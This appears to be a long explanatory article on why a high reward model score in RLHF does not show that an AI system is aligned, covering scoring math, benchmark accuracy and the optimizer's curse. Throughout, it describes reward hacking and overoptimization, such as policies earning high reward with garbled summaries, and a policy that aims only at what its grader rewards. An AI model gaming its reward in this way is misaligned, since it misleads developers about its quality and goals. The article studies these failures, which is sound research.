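# Why a high reward model score does not show that an AI system is aligned

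## What a reward model is and what its score means

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and outputs one number, an estimate of how much people would like that response compared with others to the same prompt. Developers train it on human comparisons of responses, then use it to train a second model, usually a language model, to produce responses that score well. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes it as the predominant method for aligning large language models. The score stands in for human judgment on more responses than any group of people could rate, and it is easy to mistake for the judgment itself.

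The mistake of treating a high reward as proof of alignment usually begins with a training chart. Hugging Face's *PPO Trainer* page, the manual for a widely used piece of RLHF software, describes the average reward as "the ultimate objective of the RLHF training" and adds that it "should keep going up" when training works. This is sound debugging advice, since a flat curve usually means a fault in the setup. But an engineer who watches the curve climb can easily conclude that the model is also becoming more aligned.

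The software follows an implementation by Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024), in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, and their results include a case where that conclusion fails. They trained models of three sizes to summarize posts from the forum site Reddit. Two runs of the smallest model, with one billion parameters, achieved higher reward. Yet GPT-3.5, the language model used as a judge, preferred the summaries from these runs to human-written ones less than 20% of the time. For the team's best model, with 6.9 billion parameters, the figure was nearly 80%. When the researchers read the high-reward summaries, they found words run together without spaces, as in "Mybestfriendrecentlyblockedmeinsocialmedia". A language model can also err as a judge, but this fault is obvious without one.

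A rising curve is weak evidence. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) points out that optimizing against a fixed reward model almost always raises the score from that model, whether or not people would see any improvement. The chart therefore looks much the same in a run that goes well and in one that goes badly. Hugging Face's page also gives a separate comparison, with GPT-4o mini as judge, in which the trained model had a preference rate of 64.7% and the same model before reinforcement learning had 33.0%.

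"Aligned" is a much larger claim than "preferred". An aligned system acts on the goals its developers intended, including in situations that nobody graded. Inferring alignment from the score treats the reward model as an oracle, a source whose answers are correct by definition. Oracles do exist in artificial experiments. In some of the video game and simulated robot tests in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) replaced the human with what they called a synthetic oracle, a program that always preferred whichever clip had earned more reward in the underlying task. That program could not be wrong, because the task's reward defined success, but a reward model is a network fitted to people's choices, and its scores can be wrong.

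### Why developers train a model of human judgment

The 2017 work also gives the original case for reward models. Many goals are hard to write down. To train a robot to clean a table or scramble an egg, an engineer would have to define success as a function of the robot's sensor readings, and a rough formula often produces behaviour that satisfies it but isn't what the person wanted. People can recognize a clean table without being able to define one. Having a person grade everything the system does instead is "prohibitively expensive" when training takes hundreds or thousands of hours of experience.

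Christiano and colleagues had people compare pairs of video clips one to two seconds long, trained a network to predict their choices, and then used the network's output as the reward for training an AI system. People gave feedback on less than 1% of the system's interactions, and about an hour of their time was enough to teach a simulated robot a backflip. The researchers asked for comparisons because, in some domains, people found them easier to give than absolute scores. This is also true of text, since most people can pick the better of two paragraphs but few can give one a meaningful score.

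Reward models also save a great deal of human labeling in language model training. In the summarization work by Huang and colleagues, the reward model learned from 92,858 comparisons and then scored a million summaries in each reinforcement learning run. No labeler compared those summaries, so their scores are extrapolations from the comparisons the reward model learned from.

### The pipeline

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) sets out the procedure for language models in the form most later work follows. The procedure starts with a language model that developers have fine-tuned on human-written examples. In reinforcement learning, this model is called a policy, meaning that it defines a probability distribution over possible outputs for each prompt.

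Developers first sample outputs. For each Reddit post, the OpenAI team drew summaries from the current policy, the starting policy and several baselines, and added the post author's own summary. Labelers then chose the better summary in each pair they saw. The team released 64,832 of these comparisons.

Developers then build the reward model from a copy of the fine-tuned language model. They add a layer that outputs a single number and adjust the network until its numbers predict the labelers' choices. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) describes the same construction. Huang and colleagues note that training shapes only the number the network outputs at the end-of-text marker. A response that never ends therefore has no defined score, and developers usually assign it −1 by convention.

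With the reward model in hand, developers look for outputs that score well. The simplest way is best-of-n: draw n outputs from the policy and keep the one with the highest score. This leaves the policy itself unchanged. Reinforcement learning instead alters the policy's weights so that high-scoring outputs become more likely. Its usual objective is to maximize

E[r(x, y)] − λ · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where x is a prompt, y an output drawn from the policy π, r the reward model's score, and π_ref the policy before this stage of training. KL stands for Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the policy has moved from where it began. To compute it, one draws outputs from the new policy and averages log π(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x), the logarithm of how much likelier each output has become. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and two identical policies have a divergence of zero.

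The coefficient λ sets how heavily the policy is penalized for moving away from its starting point. Stiennon and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of answer, and it discourages outputs too unlike those the reward model saw in training. The penalty may be too small to prevent such unfamiliar outputs. In the two failed runs, the divergence reached about 50 and 85 nats on summaries of at most 53 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), or roughly a nat or more per token. At the coefficient the team used, 0.05, the penalties come to only 2.5 and 4.25 points of reward, which the policy could offset by raising its score.

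The score in this objective is the proxy reward, the quantity that training increases. The true reward is the quality the score is supposed to track, and nobody can observe it directly outside artificial experiments. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) write of a "hope" that raising the proxy reward will also raise the true reward, and they assume only that the true reward encodes "at least some aspects of" human preferences.

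### What a difference in score means

The score gets its meaning from a formula that links it to choices, the Bradley-Terry model of 1952:

P(y preferred to y′) = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)), where σ(d) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d))

The sigmoid function σ turns any score difference d into a probability between 0 and 1. If two outputs have equal scores, labelers are predicted to choose each one 50% of the time. If the scores differ by 1, labelers are predicted to choose the higher-scoring output 73% of the time, rising to 88% for a difference of 2 and 98% for a difference of 4. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings is used to estimate the chance that one beats the other.

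Training fits the scores by minimizing the loss

L = −E[log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))]

averaged over the labeled pairs, where y_w is the output the labeler chose and y_l the one the labeler rejected. If the chosen output leads by one point, the pair contributes 0.31 to the loss. A tie contributes 0.69, and if the chosen output trails by a point the contribution is 1.31. The network thus learns to put chosen outputs ahead, by margins that match how consistently people choose them. Whether real labelers do choose at the predicted rates is a question for measurement, and the formula cannot settle it.

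Optimization amplifies these modest preferences. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives the known solution of the objective above, in which the best policy is proportional to π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/λ). A one-point lead therefore multiplies the odds of one output over another by e^(1/λ). With λ at 0.05, that is e^20, or about 485 million. Under full optimization, a lead that stands for a 73% preference among labelers would make the policy almost always produce one output over the other, and a one-point error in the score would have the same effect. Training does not reach this optimum in practice, but it pushes the policy in that direction.

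### Why a score has no natural zero

Suppose someone adds to every score an amount f(x) that depends on the prompt and not on the output. The difference between two outputs for the same prompt becomes

[r(x, y) + f(x)] − [r(x, y′) + f(x)] = r(x, y) − r(x, y′)

and f(x) drops out. Every predicted preference stays as it was, and so does the training loss, which means that no quantity of comparisons can determine f. The optimal policy does not change either. The shift adds the average of f to the objective, but the policy has no influence on which prompts arrive and so cannot affect that average. Rafailov and colleagues accordingly treat all reward functions that differ only in this way as one and the same.

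The responses to a prompt are like players in a chess federation who never play anyone outside it. Their ratings show how they rank against each other, but a 1,500 in one federation can't be compared with a 1,500 in another, because no games have been played between the two.

So a reward of 4 means nothing on its own. Developers usually fix the zero by convention. Stiennon and colleagues, for example, shift the scores until the human-written summaries in their dataset average 0. This sets one constant for the whole dataset but doesn't fix the baseline for each prompt. Huang and colleagues print sample scores from their largest reward model that show the effect. For a post about unwanted feelings for a friend, a machine-written summary scored 1.35 and the human-written one −1.66. For a post about a mother's loud television, a machine-written summary scored 1.33 and the human-written one 1.34.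 The two machine-written summaries scored almost the same, but the scores imply a 95% chance that a person would prefer the first to its human-written counterpart and only an even chance for the second.

The overall level of the scores can also drift while a developer trains the reward model. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) reports that scores inflated with longer training, while the gap between chosen and rejected responses stayed about the same. A higher score from a later version of such a model does not mean that the model has become better at telling good responses from bad.

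A rise in average score during training is easier to interpret than a single average, provided that the reward model and the mix of prompts stay fixed, because the unknown offsets cancel in the difference between the starting and final scores. That difference is the average gain over the starting policy, but it does not correspond to a single win rate. If every response gains 4 points over the one it replaces, the formula predicts a 98% preference for the new responses. If half of them gain 8 points and half gain nothing, the average gain is still 4, but the predicted preference is about 75%.

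The arbitrary zero point of a reward model's score can mislead a person reading the number, but it doesn't harm training. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a proxy that equals the true reward plus a constant. Every score is off by the same amount, but the proxy still ranks outputs perfectly, so using it to pick outputs causes no systematic loss of quality. Errors that favour particular kinds of output can harm training, because optimization selects for those outputs.

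### From a high score to an aligned system

Getting from "this policy scores high" to "this policy is aligned" takes four claims:

1. The reward model predicts the labels. Given two outputs like those in its training data, it scores higher the one that labelers would choose.
2. It still predicts the labels on the outputs that optimization finds.
3. The labels track what is good.
4. The policy's behaviour under grading reflects its goals, so that it will act the same way where nobody grades it.

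Developers routinely check whether the reward model predicts labels by holding back some labeled comparisons from training and counting how often the model's scores agree with those labels. A good result applies to outputs similar to those in the comparisons.

Optimization produces other kinds of output. The policy starts close to the model whose outputs the labelers saw and moves away from it with every update. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) argues that because of this drift, the standard procedure may miss the best policy even with unlimited training data. The reward model still assigns a value to any string of tokens, as *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) notes, whether or not the string makes sense to a person. Summaries without spaces were surely rare among the labelers' comparisons, so their high scores had little basis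 in anyone's judgment.

This is an instance of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. It also applies to rewards that are not learned. Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, describes a run in which a hand-written program computed the reward, which climbed for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell. The problem differs from ordinary overfitting, in which a model memorizes its training examples and does worse on new ones. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that an over-optimized policy does get better at earning the proxy reward, on new prompts as well as old, but the proxy no longer tracks the goal. Testing on new prompts with the same reward model will therefore not expose the problem. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) goes further and claims that the reward and KL curves together give no sign of the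 decline. That is a little too strong, since Huang and colleagues did notice that the KL divergence in their failed runs looked high. But they had no threshold for when a high value became harmful, and they needed an outside judge to show that the summaries were bad.

A reward model that perfectly predicted labelers' judgments of every possible output would still reproduce their mistakes. Stiennon and colleagues report that labelers in an earlier project gave high ratings to summaries that the researchers considered fairly poor. In response, they gave labelers detailed instructions and regular feedback, and reached 77% agreement between labelers and researchers, slightly above the 73% agreement among the researchers. Careful supervision can evidently bring labelers into line with a research team on a contained task like summarizing forum posts. Open-ended conversation is harder, because the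 user's interests are less clear and a labeler may prefer a flattering answer. Labelers working under controlled conditions may also want different things from the people who later use the product.

Even flawless labels would not settle the claim about goals, because a reward model's only inputs are a prompt and an output. A policy that aims to help the user and one that aims to produce whatever its grader rewards could give the same outputs on every graded prompt. They would then receive the same scores, and no improvement to the reward model could separate them, because their outputs would differ only on prompts that nobody graded.

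## How accurate reward models are and what accuracy leaves out

A reward model's accuracy is the share of held-out pairs in which it gives the higher score to the response the labeler chose. Random guessing would average 50%. Accuracy depends only on which score is higher, so a pair counts the same whether the chosen response scores 0.01 points higher or 5 points higher.

### How often people agree with each other

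People often disagree about which response is better, and this limits how well any model can predict their choices. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT models, reports that the labelers who supplied the training data agreed with each other on 72.6% of comparisons. A separate group, whose choices were not used for training, agreed on 77.3%. The team also divided its labelers into five groups, trained reward models on four and tested them on the fifth. The reward models predicted the choices of the labelers they were trained on 72.4% of the time and those of the new labelers 69.6% of the time. They were therefore nearly as good as a second labeler at predicting a labeler's choice, and most of what they learned carried over to new people.

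An accuracy of 72% may be close to the best a reward model can achieve, because labelers often disagree with each other. Suppose two randomly selected labelers agree on 73% of pairs, and each test pair carries one labeler's choice. If the majority were the same size on every pair, it would include 84% of labelers (0.84² + 0.16² ≈ 0.73), and a model that always picked the majority's favourite would score 84%. If labelers instead agreed unanimously on some pairs and split evenly on the rest, the same model would score only 73%. The best possible accuracy lies between these two figures.

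Agreement also depends on what people are comparing. Stiennon and colleagues found that researchers agreed on about 65% of the hardest pairs of summaries and 80% of the easiest. After the researchers discussed the comparisons, agreement rose to about 95%, which suggests that much of the disagreement came from details one reader noticed and another missed. Annotators for the benchmark *RMB* (2024) agreed more often about harmlessness (86% of comparisons) than about helpfulness (70%).

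Some disagreement between annotators reflects real differences of opinion. *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) examined datasets in which several people had judged the same item. In one, annotators took opposite sides on 46% of pairs. In another, 24% of responses received both low and high ratings for helpfulness. A standard reward model can represent an even split only by giving both responses the same score, so it can't distinguish that split from a pair that nobody has strong feelings about.

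### Benchmark scores in 2025 and 2026

Researchers compare reward models using shared test sets. The first widely used one, *RewardBench* (2024), pairs each prompt with a better and a worse response. Its successor, *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), has 1,865 prompts, most of them unreleased questions from real chatbot users. For most prompts, the model must pick the one correct response out of four, so guessing gets 25%. The team mostly avoided using people's preferences to decide which response was correct. For example, a program checks whether a response obeyed an instruction such as "Answer without the letter u". High scores therefore show that a reward model can recognize correct answers, which is related to predicting labelers' choices but not the same.

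Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, an open reward model with eight billion parameters, had the highest score in the team's published results, at 84.1%. Averages can hide large differences between subjects. This model's results ranged from 66.3% on precise instructions to 98.4% on spotting off-topic answers. *Support Vector Rubrics* (2026) compares a Skywork reward model with a judge that applies written criteria. Skywork had the higher average over three benchmarks and led by 24 points on RewardBench 2's safety questions, but it trailed by 18 points on precise instructions.

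Reward models have improved quickly on some tests. RM-Bench, another benchmark, sorts its pairs by difficulty. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) reproduces scores on the hard pairs of 42.1% for an earlier Skywork model with 27 billion parameters and 93.5% for the best model in the newer Skywork series. The earlier model's score is worse than guessing, so something about those pairs must have drawn it towards the wrong answer.

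A strong result on one test may not carry over to another. *PRMB* (2026) tests reward models on long counseling conversations, where the leader on RewardBench 2 falls behind an older model that it beats easily elsewhere:

| Test | Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | InternLM2-20B-Reward |
|---|---|---|
| RewardBench 2 | 84.1% | 56.3% |
| RM-Bench, average | 92.8% | 72.1% |
| PRMB, pairs | 73.1% | 81.2% |
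| PRMB, best of several responses | 45.6% | 57.6% |

Reward models also grade AI agents that operate computers. On *OSReward* (2026), a benchmark for these reward models, Claude Opus 4.8 was the most accurate at 89.7%, just below the roughly 90% that the paper gives as a common working threshold for use in training.

Test material in the training data can also inflate benchmark scores. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) notes that Skywork removed 4,957 pairs from an earlier training set because they overlapped with RewardBench prompts. Malik and colleagues found that leading models scored 20 or more points lower on their new benchmark than on the original RewardBench, though part of that drop must come from choosing among four responses instead of two.

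### Equal accuracy, different scores

Many networks can fit the same labeled comparisons equally well but score unfamiliar text very differently. Machine learning researchers call this underspecification.

In *Helping or Herding?* (2023), Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues trained reward models that differed only in their random seeds. A seed sets the network's initial weights and the order or sample of data it sees, and developers normally treat the choice as arbitrary. The team pretrained five language models from scratch at each of three sizes, up to three billion parameters, and turned each one into a reward model five times per task, which gave 25 reward models per task and size. These were about equally accurate on held-out data. For summaries of Reddit posts, the largest ones averaged 71.4% accuracy with a standard deviation of 0.8 points.

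The researchers then had the reward models choose the best of 16 outputs. Two models with different pretraining seeds picked different outputs more than half the time, both for summaries and for a chat assistant's replies. Some of these differences may be harmless, since the top two summaries can be about equally good. But reward models with other pretraining seeds gave the winning outputs significantly lower scores than the model that had picked them, and this gap did not disappear in the larger models. At least part of each winning output's high score was therefore specific to the model that picked it.

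As reinforcement learning trained the policy, the reward models increasingly disagreed about how to rank its outputs, especially when the penalty for moving away from the starting policy was weak. A developer could not have predicted this from held-out accuracy, because it was nearly the same for all the models. Such disagreement is one reason some developers combine several reward models.

### Whether accuracy predicts the quality of the trained policy

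Most developers care about accuracy because they expect a more accurate reward model to train a better policy. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) tested this expectation in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*. They trained ten reward models from the same eight-billion-parameter language model, randomly reversing a different share of the training labels for each. They then used each reward model in turn as the gold model, whose scores they treated as correct by definition, and the other nine as proxies. This produced 90 proxy-gold pairs.

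For each pair, the team measured the proxy's accuracy on RewardBench, with the gold model deciding which answers were right. They also optimized a policy against the proxy and calculated

(J(π) − J(π₀)) / (J(π*) − J(π₀))

where J is the average gold score, π₀ the starting policy, π the policy optimized against the proxy, and π* one optimized in the same way against the gold model itself. A value of 1 means that the proxy worked as well as the truth would have. A negative value means that optimization left the policy worse than it started.

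More accurate proxies tended to give better policies. The rank correlation between accuracy and policy quality was 0.75 when the proxy picked the best of 1,280 outputs and 0.61 for reinforcement learning (1 would mean that the two orderings matched exactly). Wen and colleagues call the relationship weak, which understates it. But accuracy accounted for only about 57% of the variation in policy quality in the first case and 41% in the second (the squares of the ordinary correlations, 0.75 and 0.64). The correlation was sometimes much weaker within a subject. For math prompts, accuracy had a correlation of 0.61 with the quality of best-of-n answers, but only 0.15 with their quality after reinforcement learning.

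The team also studied overoptimization, in which further optimization raises the proxy reward but lowers the true reward. If a proxy's errors were random noise added to the true reward, and both followed a bell curve, accuracy alone would determine how much of the policy's gain was real. At 75% accuracy, half the gain would be real. Some of the measured pairs were far from this prediction. With one gold model, the gold score hardly dropped however far the researchers optimized. With another, it fell noticeably for nearly every proxy, although the proxies' accuracies were similar. Two reward models can therefore make equally many mistakes on a test set but differ in whether optimization exploits those mistakes.

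Tests with practical reward models give similar results. Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models pick the best of 16 answers to questions from seven standard evaluations, and each model's average result had a correlation of 0.87 with its RewardBench 2 score. But when they used 17 reward models for reinforcement learning, only very low-scoring ones gave worse policies, while those with benchmark scores between 49.8 and 68.5 gave about equally good ones. Some of the highest-scoring reward models hardly helped because they came from a different line of language models than the policy. The team concluded that accuracy is necessary for good training but not sufficient. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reports a negative correlation, among top models, between the original RewardBench score and the quality of the trained policy.

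A less accurate reward model can train a higher-rated policy. In an October 2026 experiment, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026, *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*) trained language models to judge which of two stories was better, then used their verdicts to train story-writing policies. Some judges wrote out their reasoning before the verdict, and others gave only the verdict. The reasoning judges were more accurate at every model size. Yet in seven of eight matched comparisons, the policies trained with the verdict-only judges reached a higher peak rating from a larger reference model.

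With four-billion-parameter judges, the policy trained with the verdict-only judge peaked at 961 Elo points. The policy trained with the reasoning judge peaked at 803, then fell to 501 as training continued. At that same point, a policy trained with an off-the-shelf version of the reasoning judge scored 542, even though that version was only 60.0% accurate, compared with 83.2% for the specially trained one. However, the researchers also trained the two kinds of judge differently, and the reference model is itself a learned judge that matched readers' votes on 79% of held-out story pairs. A small follow-up with a different judge was inconclusive. The result is therefore good evidence that accuracy can fail to predict training outcomes, but weak evidence that reasoning makes a judge worse for training.

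### Reward variance and the speed of learning

Razin and colleagues identify one thing that accuracy misses, which is how far apart the scores are. They define the reward variance for a prompt x as

Var[r(x, y)] = E[(r(x, y) − E[r(x, y′)])²]

where y and y′ are outputs drawn from the current policy. The variance is high if the outputs the policy is likely to produce get clearly different scores. It is low if they all get nearly the same score, even if the scores are in exactly the right order.

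Reinforcement learning depends on these differences. In the simplest kind of policy, with one adjustable number for each possible output, the reward changes the number for output y in proportion to

π(y|x) · (r(x, y) − average score)

An output that scores close to the average therefore hardly changes in probability. An output the policy almost never produces hardly changes either, whatever its score, because π(y|x) is close to zero. If all the likely outputs score about the same, their probabilities hardly change and training stalls.

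The first theorem gives a minimum for the training time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount. With other factors held constant, this minimum is proportional to the variance raised to the power −1/3, so cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 makes it ten times longer. The minimum applies to the true reward as well as the proxy.

Training with a perfectly accurate reward model can therefore be arbitrarily slow. The model could give almost identical scores to the outputs the policy is likely to produce, and very different scores only to outputs that almost never occur. Training can be faster with a reward model that gets nearly every comparison wrong, if it scores one good output much higher than everything else. The proof covers the simple kind of policy described above and assumes exact calculations that are impossible for a real language model. Another theorem shows that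 the best reward model for one starting policy can be a poor one for another, since the two policies are likely to produce different outputs.

Experiments with models of up to eight billion parameters agree with the theory. In the main one, Razin and colleagues treated an existing reward model's scores as the true reward and trained a language model with 2.8 billion parameters against several proxies. One proxy ranked outputs exactly as the true reward did, but the researchers had compressed the differences between its scores, reducing its variance to 0.11. The others had variances between 0.31 and 0.63 and correctly ranked only 59% to 66% of pairs of the language model's own outputs. The perfectly accurate proxy raised the true reward significantly more slowly than the less accurate ones. Across all the reward models, variance had a correlation of 0.83 with the improvement in true reward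 after one pass through the training data. An average of variance and accuracy had a correlation of 0.94.

These results concern the speed of learning, and they give no reason to think that optimizing an inaccurate reward model for a long time is harmless. When the researchers trained on a proxy for long enough, the true reward levelled off sooner than when they trained on the true reward directly, and it could start to fall. High variance makes a policy quickly learn whatever the reward model scores highly, including what it scores highly by mistake. In a separate experiment with publicly available reward models, the one with the highest variance produced the largest rise in its own score for every policy, but because it was inaccurate, the true reward did not rise to match.

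### Which features drive the score

Accuracy also doesn't show why a reward model ranks one response above another. One model might score the better answer higher because it is correct, and another because it is well written. If correct answers in the test set also tend to be well written, both models could get the same accuracy, but only the second would tend to give high scores to well-written answers that are wrong.

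Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025), in *SEAL*, measure these influences with what they call feature imprint. They studied an open reward model before and after its developers trained it on 160,800 pairs of conversations that Anthropic had collected to teach helpfulness and harmlessness. GPT-4 Turbo, a language model, labeled each conversation for 19 features. Two were targets, helpfulness and harmlessness. The other 17 were what the team calls spoilers, such as eloquence and positive tone, which a reward model may learn to reward by accident. The researchers then fitted the equation

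r(t) = α + Σ β_f · t_f + error

where t is a conversation, t_f is 1 if it has feature f and 0 if not, and α allows for differences between prompts. The imprint β_f is the number of points that a feature adds to the score when the other labeled features stay the same.

Training moved the imprints in the intended direction. The harmlessness imprint rose from −0.85 to 2.09, so a model that had penalized harmless text came to reward it. The eloquence imprint fell from 1.40 to 0.81, which is still a large effect. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a lead of 0.81 points corresponds to a 69% chance that people would prefer the eloquent response to an otherwise similar one. The remaining eloquence imprint could reflect a real preference among labelers or a tendency the network learned elsewhere.

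Even on its training data, the reward model disagreed with the human choice in 26% of pairs. The human label may be doubtful in many of these pairs. Among the pairs that the reward model got wrong both before and after training, GPT-4 Turbo agreed with the human label only 34% of the time, compared with 86% for the pairs it got right both times. But the two models could make the same mistakes, so their agreement does not prove the labelers wrong.

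The researchers then had another language model rewrite a random 1% of the pairs in a different tone while keeping the meaning. The reward model's agreement with the human choices fell from 74% to 71%. Changes in positive tone were the only significant cause. When the chosen response lost its positive tone or the rejected one gained a positive tone, the odds of a new error rose by 12% to 13%. The effect is small, but the rewriting was mild and was not designed to fool the reward model.

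Feature imprint depends on the labels it uses, and Revel and colleagues found that other language models labeled some features differently. The method can only detect features on its list. It also measures association, so an unlisted feature that often accompanies eloquence could account for part of eloquence's imprint.

### What high accuracy supports

High accuracy on held-out pairs is good evidence that a reward model will correctly rank other pairs with similar prompts, responses and human judges. This justifies using the model to choose among a few ordinary outputs on familiar subjects, as the 0.87 correlation for best-of-16 selection suggests. A reward model with low accuracy is unlikely to guide training well, because it cannot reliably rank even familiar outputs.

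A reward model that is accurate on one set of outputs can be much less accurate on another. Razin and colleagues trained one proxy reward model only on responses from an existing dataset. It ranked 76% of pairs from that dataset correctly, but only 59% of pairs written by the policy itself. Another proxy, trained only on the policy's own outputs, ranked 63% of the dataset pairs and 66% of the policy's pairs correctly. The first looks much better on the usual test, which uses dataset pairs, but the second is more accurate on the text it would score when the policy's training begins.

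Wen and colleagues found that taking the test responses from the policy they were about to optimize did not consistently improve their predictions of the final result. Those responses came from the policy before optimization, and training then moves the policy towards outputs that neither test set contains.

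## Why choosing outputs by score makes the score overstate quality

When someone chooses an output because of its reward model score, that score tends to be too high. This happens even if the reward model has no bias and is no less accurate on unusual text than on ordinary text. In *The Optimizer's Curse*, Smith and Winkler (2006) showed the same effect in business decisions. When an analyst estimates the value of several options and recommends the one with the highest estimate, that option is worth less, on average, than the analyst estimated.

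### The optimizer's curse

The highest of several estimates tends to overstate the value of the option it describes, even when each estimate is unbiased, meaning its errors average zero. In Smith and Winkler's simplest example, three options are all worth exactly zero, and the estimate for each is a random draw from a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, because picking the highest estimate means picking the one with the highest error. With ten options, the average rises to 1.54. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, compares this to taking the best grade from several exams.

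The notes also give a short proof that works for any unbiased estimates. Write v for an option's true value and e for its estimate. Let c be the chosen option, which has the highest estimate, and b the option that is truly best. Then

e_c − v_c ≥ e_c − v_b ≥ e_b − v_b

The first step holds because no option is worth more than b, and the second because no option has a higher estimate than c. The right-hand side averages zero because the estimate for b is unbiased. The left-hand side is the amount by which the estimate overstates the chosen option's value, so that amount averages zero or more.

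The curse is weaker when the options clearly differ in value. If the three options are worth −1, 0 and 1, the analyst picks the best one 73% of the time, and the winning estimate is too high by 0.54 on average. (The original paper gave 0.22 because of a simulation error, which Smith and Winkler corrected in 2007.) If the options are worth −3, 0 and 3, the average overstatement is only 0.07. A policy's answers to one prompt are often close in quality, which puts best-of-n selection nearer to the end of this range with the larger overstatement.

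Errors that all the options share cause less overstatement. Smith and Winkler consider two equally good options whose estimates are each equally likely to be too high or too low by a fixed amount. If the errors are independent, there is a 75% chance that the winning estimate is too high. If the errors always match, the chance is 50% and there is no overstatement on average. A reward model that overrates every response to a prompt equally therefore adds no further overstatement when someone chooses among those responses.

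### How much of a high score is real

A simple model shows how large the overstatement can be. Suppose that the score S is the sum of true quality T and an error N, which are independent and normally distributed with mean zero. Define

k = Var(T) / (Var(T) + Var(N))

The quantity T − kS has zero correlation with S, because the covariance of T and S is Var(T) and the variance of S is Var(T) + Var(N). For normal variables, zero correlation means independence, so T − kS averages zero whatever the score. The average true quality of outputs with score s is therefore

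E[T | S = s] = s · Var(T) / (Var(T) + Var(N))

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give a version for reward models that also allows nonzero means.

If quality and error both have a variance of 1, true quality makes up half of any score on average, as in the earlier case of a reward model with 75% accuracy. The scores have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The highest of 1,000 draws from a standard normal distribution averages 3.24, so the winning score in best-of-1,000 averages 3.24 × 1.41, or about 4.6. The winner's true quality averages half of that, or about 2.3.

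| Outputs drawn | Average winning score | Average true quality of the winner |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 |

Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a score of 4.6 implies that people would prefer the winner to an average output 99% of the time, while a true quality of 2.3 implies that they would prefer it 91% of the time. Selection has produced an output that is much better than average, though not as good as its score suggests.

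A less accurate reward model can give the winning output a higher score. If the error variance is 3 instead of 1, the scores are more spread out, and the highest score among 1,000 outputs averages 6.5. Only a quarter of that reflects true quality, so the winning output's true quality averages 1.6. Anyone comparing the two systems by their scores would choose the one with the worse output.

Smith and Winkler propose correcting for the curse by combining each estimate with prior knowledge of how much the options usually vary. In this example, that means multiplying every score by k. The corrected score doesn't overstate the winner's quality on average, but the same output still wins because every score shrinks by the same factor. The correction also requires knowing the two variances separately, and a developer who sees only scores knows only their sum. Ben-Haim raises the same problem of where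 the probabilities for such a correction would come from.

### Why more optimization can make outputs worse

True quality rises in every row of the table above. Gao and colleagues point out that this must happen if independent normal noise is the only problem, since a higher score always means higher expected quality. Their experiments nevertheless found that true reward eventually fell as optimization continued, so noise of this kind cannot be the whole explanation. (Errors with heavier tails than a normal distribution can cause a decline by themselves, as *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows.)

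Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline to outputs unlike those in the reward model's training data. In their example, a reward model trained on data where longer answers were always better may learn that longer is better without limit.

This can happen with a reward model that makes no ranking mistakes on its training data. Suppose an answer's true quality is 2ℓ − ℓ²/4, where ℓ is its length in hundreds of words. Quality rises up to 400 words and then falls as the answer becomes tedious. Suppose also that the labelers saw only answers of 100 to 200 words, and the reward model learned the straight line 0.5 + 1.25ℓ. Within that range, the line ranks every pair correctly and is off by at most about 0.06 points.

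| Length in words | Score | True quality |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.75 | 1.75 |
| 200 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 400 | 5.5 | 4.0 |
| 600 | 8.0 | 3.0 |
| 800 | 10.5 | 0 |

Optimization helps at first, because longer answers are better up to 400 words. Beyond that length, the score keeps rising at the same rate while quality falls. No test on answers of 100 to 200 words could have revealed the problem, because the reward model gets all of those comparisons right.

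The optimization method affects how quickly the policy reaches such outputs. Best-of-n can only return outputs that the starting policy wrote. If that policy writes an 800-word answer once in a million attempts, best-of-1,000 has a 0.1% chance of finding one. Reinforcement learning can reach such answers in steps, because each update makes slightly longer answers more common and the next update starts from those.

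### Four variants of Goodhart's law

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms, two of which are noise and unfamiliar outputs. It calls the noise mechanism regressional Goodhart, in which choosing by an imperfect measure also selects for the measure's errors. In the *Helping or Herding?* experiments, for example, part of each winning score was specific to the reward model that gave it. Regressional Goodhart occurs with any inexact measure, but *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls it the easiest variant to beat, because a statistical correction can allow for it.

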